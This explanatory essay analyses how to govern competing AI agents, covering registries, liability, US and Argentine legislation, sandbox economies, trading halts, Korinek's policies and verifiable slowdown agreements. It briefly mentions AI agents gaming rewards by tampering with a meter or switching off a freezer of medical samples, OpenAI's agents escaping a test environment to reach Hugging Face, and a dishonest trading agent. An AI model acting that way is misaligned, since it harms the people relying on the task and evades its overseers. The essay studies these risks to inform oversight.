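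Measures aimed at single agents can improve human control, but they don't end persistent competition, because the other agents keep competing. New rules for how agents interact don't end it either, though they can change what it rewards, as the tax on automated tasks would. Limiting the supply of chips and power could end the competition altogether, since agents can't compete without them. But this would work only until automated firms made their own chips, because outsiders could then no longer withhold them.

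### Registration and liability

A court can hold someone responsible for an agent only if it can find out whose agent it is. Hadfield and Koh point out that people needed a way to identify one another once they began to trade with strangers. The Qin dynasty in China imposed legal surnames as early as the fourth century BC, partly to collect taxes, and American firms have to register with a state before they can sue or be sued in its courts. AI agents have no equivalent. In the simulated used-car market, a register that tied each account to its owner would have let buyers see which accounts belonged to the dishonest agent.

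Hadfield and Koh consider, as one way to assign responsibility, a law requiring every agent to have a registered person or company that answers for everything it does. However, courts rarely hold people liable for harm they couldn't foresee or prevent. People are also usually liable only for what their agents had the authority to do, or seemed to have. If an agent is told only to make $1 million, it is hard to say what lies outside its authority.

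The alternative is to treat the agent as a legal person, like a corporation. It could then sue and be sued, and would need assets that a court could seize. If an agent with $10,000 caused $1 million of damage, its victims could recover only 1% of their losses. An owner would therefore prefer to divide risky work among many agents with few assets, so the law would also have to require a minimum of capital or insurance.

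Werbach's *Agents, Inc* proposes a register of agents with three tiers. The lowest tier gives an agent an identifying number, and fuller registration brings legal protections. Limited liability would give owners a reason to register, and courts could remove it as a last resort.

Registration would also make it easier to keep records of how agents behave, but Hadfield and Koh warn that permanent records can do harm. One accidental breach of contract could shut an agent out for good. If everyone chose agents with long, favourable records, better newcomers might get no work.

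Another proposal is to license agents that work in fields such as law, finance and critical infrastructure. A licensing authority would have trouble deciding what to require. Regulators can judge a car by testing the finished car, but to judge an advanced AI model they also need to know about its data and training, which developers keep secret.

### What legislators have done

No country had enacted a comprehensive law on AI agents as of 2026, according to Forkast, but some older laws apply to them. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that an American statute upholds contracts made by "electronic agents", provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the person bound by the contract. Courts have to decide when an action is attributable.

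Since 1 January 2026, companies that develop, modify or use AI can't defend themselves in a California civil case by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, as the law firm Baker Botts explains. But *Civil Code section 1714.46* still lets them present evidence about whether they could have foreseen the harm, so the law doesn't resolve the difficulty that Hadfield and Koh describe.

The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill that Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) announced in July, resembles their proposal for a register. It would create a registry of trusted consumer agents at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Warner introduced the bill on the day OpenAI reported its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Under the June draft, providers could register by vouching for themselves, and the FTC or an independent body would evaluate them within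 180 days, Biometric Update reports. Paubox, which sells secure email, says the FTC could remove violators from the registry but couldn't stop platforms from dealing with them.

The draft bill published by Senator Mark Warner's office could make competition more intense, since its stated purpose is to promote competition and make it easier for consumers to switch between online services. The bill concerns agents that act for individuals, so it would probably not cover a firm's own pricing agent.

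Several American states have rejected legal personhood for AI. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* lists bans in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Oklahoma's lower house passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). A Missouri House bill would also forbid AI systems to serve as company directors or managers. This comes close to a ban on automated firms, but a company could probably comply by appointing a human manager who approved whatever its agents decided.

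Argentina's government has proposed nearly the opposite. Its bill would allow a "non-human corporation" run by AI agents without human shareholders, although a person would still have to answer for its debts, according to The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026). The company, not the AI, would have legal personality, according to BusinessDay. An article published by Argentina's Presidencia de la Nación argues that the riskier a company is, the more it needs legal personality, because that status identifies the assets creditors can claim. This helps victims only if the company has enough assets to pay them.

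### Sandbox economies

Other proposals concern the markets that agents use. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked markets in which AI agents trade with one another. Such an economy can emerge as companies adopt agents, or somebody can design it. It is permeable if it and the human economy affect each other, and sealed otherwise.

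| | Permeable | Sealed |
|---|---|---|
| **Emergent** | Agents trade in the ordinary economy | Agents trade only with one another because people find it hard to deal with them |
| **Designed** | A city lets agents bid for delivery slots | Researchers test agents in a simulation |

Tomašev and colleagues think the world is heading for an emergent, highly permeable agent economy. They recommend designing one with limited permeability, so that a crash among agents would be less likely to spread to people's jobs and savings. For example, agents could use their own currency, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money.

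People could also use this currency to share resources more fairly. Tomašev and colleagues describe an auction, based on an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in which everyone's agent starts with the same amount and bids for resources such as computing power. The outcome passes Dworkin's "envy test" if nobody would prefer what another person's agent bought plus its unspent money. Suppose two students' agents start with 100 credits each. One spends 80 on computing for a physics simulation, and the other spends 90 on access to a medical database. The outcome passes if neither student would swap purchases and leftover credits with the other.

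Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that equal budgets don't make agents equally good at bidding. The envy test could miss this difference in skill, because people in Anthropic's market mostly didn't notice when a weaker agent got them worse prices. The auction would also need another way to account for people who have no agent.

In a "mission economy", agents would earn currency for progress towards a public goal, such as reducing a university's energy use. Governments have tried similar policies without AI, and critics say these impose goals from above, favour particular industries and can damage other goals. AI agents may also find ways to collect a reward without doing the intended work. An agent that earned credits for saving electricity might tamper with the meter, or switch off a freezer full of medical samples.

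A useful agent market is also hard to seal off from the outside economy. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a completely sealed market would be useless, since an agent that books a hotel has to deal with a real hotel. Online games had the same problem. *On Virtual Economies* (2002) observed that each large online game seemed to develop an economy that traded with the outside world, with players selling game items for real money on sites such as eBay. Some companies discouraged these sales, while others tolerated them because they thought it practically impossible to close off their games, according to *Open at the Top; Open at the Bottom*.

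No single company or government controls how open the agent economy is to the human economy. If one marketplace forbids agents to exchange their currency for dollars and another allows it, many traders will prefer the second. The first marketplace is then under pressure to allow the exchange too, and only a common rule removes that pressure.

Sealing agents off from outside systems is more practical in tests than in real use. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) describes simulated economies in which governments could try out a tax or a market rule before adopting it. But agents can get out of even a test environment, as OpenAI's agents did when they reached Hugging Face.

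### Trading halts

Stock exchanges have decades of experience stopping and restarting markets. American exchanges introduced market-wide halts, known as circuit breakers, after October 1987, when share prices fell by more than a fifth in one day. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. A separate rule pauses trading in a single share for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds.

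Trading halts improve human control by giving people time to find out what is happening. They also remove the competitive pressure to keep trading, because every trader has to stop at the same time, so nobody loses business to a rival that carries on.

The evidence that market-wide trading halts calm markets is mixed. On four days in March 2020, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 triggered a halt. The index closed between 5% and 12% down on those days and never reached the 13% fall that would have triggered a second halt. This is consistent with a calming effect, but nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without the halts.

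Trading halts worked much worse in China in January 2016. New rules stopped trading for 15 minutes after prices fell by 5% and for the rest of the day after they fell by 7%. On 7 January, prices reached both limits after about 15 minutes of actual trading, and the regulator suspended the rules that night. Once prices had fallen by 5%, traders had a reason to sell before the second limit locked them in, and their sales pushed prices towards it. The American limits are further apart, which probably weakens this effect.

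Halts can also disrupt related markets. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading almost 1,300 times in fewer than 500 shares and funds. Traders then found it hard to value funds that held the paused shares, and some funds traded far below the value of their holdings.

Most markets for goods and services have no central exchange that could impose a halt. Payment companies, large online marketplaces and firms that rent out computing could impose one together, but they would need an agreed trigger and the legal power to act on it. They would also have to cover nearly all the trade. If a tenth of payments went through companies that ignored the halt, agents could move their business to those companies.

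Tomašev and colleagues propose a narrower response, in which automated overseers freeze a faulty agent or hold up a suspicious transaction, and people review only the hardest cases. Even rare mistakes would add up. If overseers watched 10,000 product markets and wrongly stopped each one on one day in a thousand, they would stop an average of ten healthy markets a day.

A pause in share trading does little harm to most people, but stopping food orders could leave shops empty. For essential goods, it may be safer to freeze agents' prices but let them keep selling. This would interrupt a price war or a runaway increase, though sellers might withdraw their goods if their costs had risen.

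### Korinek's three policies

Trading halts would not help people if machines gradually outbid them for land or energy. Korinek attributes this danger to the scarcity of resources that nobody can produce more of, and suggests three long-run policies.

A guaranteed subsistence income would give everyone enough to live on, and could become cheaper if technology reduced the cost of necessities. In the earlier example from Korinek's model, where machines are highly productive, the land could support 400 machines if there were no people, or about 308 if 50 people were guaranteed a living. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications*, Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz conclude that, under plausible conditions, governments could compensate the losers through taxes that don't distort the economy. A tax on land is the usual example, because it doesn't reduce the amount of land.

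Korinek's second policy, a "human reservation", would give people restricted property rights. Suppose people in the example own a quarter of the land and machines own the rest. If people farm their share without machines, it supports 25 people. If they rent it to whoever pays most and also work for wages, about 52 can live on their income, because the machines get more out of the land. The law might let people rent out the land but not sell it, since a family that sold would lose the income permanently.

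The third policy is to steer technical progress, for instance by subsidising tools that help nurses instead of robots that replace them. This could delay closed production by keeping human work necessary. It could also make care more expensive, and officials would have to predict which inventions will help workers.

None of these policies ends the competition, but the first two would limit what people could lose from it. Both depend on a government that is willing and able to enforce them. According to the Darden School of Business, Korinek thinks technology could make everyone better off but that the political will seems lacking.

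### Agreements to slow down

Land can't move abroad when a government taxes or reserves it, but AI companies can respond to regulation by building their next data centre in another country. Argentina hopes to attract them with unregulated AI, low taxes and its new type of company, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*. osna.fm's *Argentina Plans Legal Framework for Humanless AI Companies* reports that Federico Sturzenegger, Argentina's minister of deregulation, has warned that Europe could lose its AI production if it doesn't change its laws.

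Suppose a country does 30% of the world's AI training and cuts it by half. If four-fifths of the lost work moves abroad, the world total falls by only 3%, so the country gives up half its training for little benefit.

A country acting alone is more effective when the activity can't move elsewhere. The Netherlands could slow chip production worldwide by restricting sales of ASML's most advanced machines, at least until someone else learned to make them. A country with many customers can also set rules for anyone who sells to them. A lender that wants Canadian borrowers has to follow Canadian law, even if its agents run on computers in Argentina.

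An agreement prevents this displacement if it includes every country that could take over the work. For the most advanced AI, that mainly means the United States and China, along with the countries that make chips and chip-making machines. If they all slowed down, none would fall behind the others, so the agreement could halt even persistent competition. It would also delay the AI's benefits, such as new medicines.

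Each government would also have to believe that it could detect cheating in time. In the lenders' example, a lender that secretly removes its reviewers gains 2 million a year until its rival finds out, and loses 3 million a year afterwards. If it values each year's profit at 90% of the previous year's, the truce holds even when cheating stays hidden for eight years. At 70%, it holds for two years but not three. These delays are tolerable only because the rival can still retaliate. If a country could secretly build an AI that gave it lasting dominance, inspectors would have to find the project before it succeeded.

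Inspectors would first need to know where the advanced chips are. Few companies make them, and a large data centre uses so much electricity that it is hard to hide. Finding out what the chips are doing is harder, because the same ones can serve customers or train a new model. Developers could save regular snapshots of each model during training, and inspectors could rerun random stretches to check that each snapshot leads to the next. If 5% of the stretches were false, checking 50 would give a 92% chance of finding at least one. These checks would not cover chips that a country had not declared.

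A limit on chips also becomes weaker as software improves. Suppose an agreement bans training runs that use more than 100,000 chips, and the number needed for the same result halves every year. After five years, about 3,100 chips would be enough to train a model the agreement was meant to prevent. The members would have to keep lowering the limit, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller data centres.
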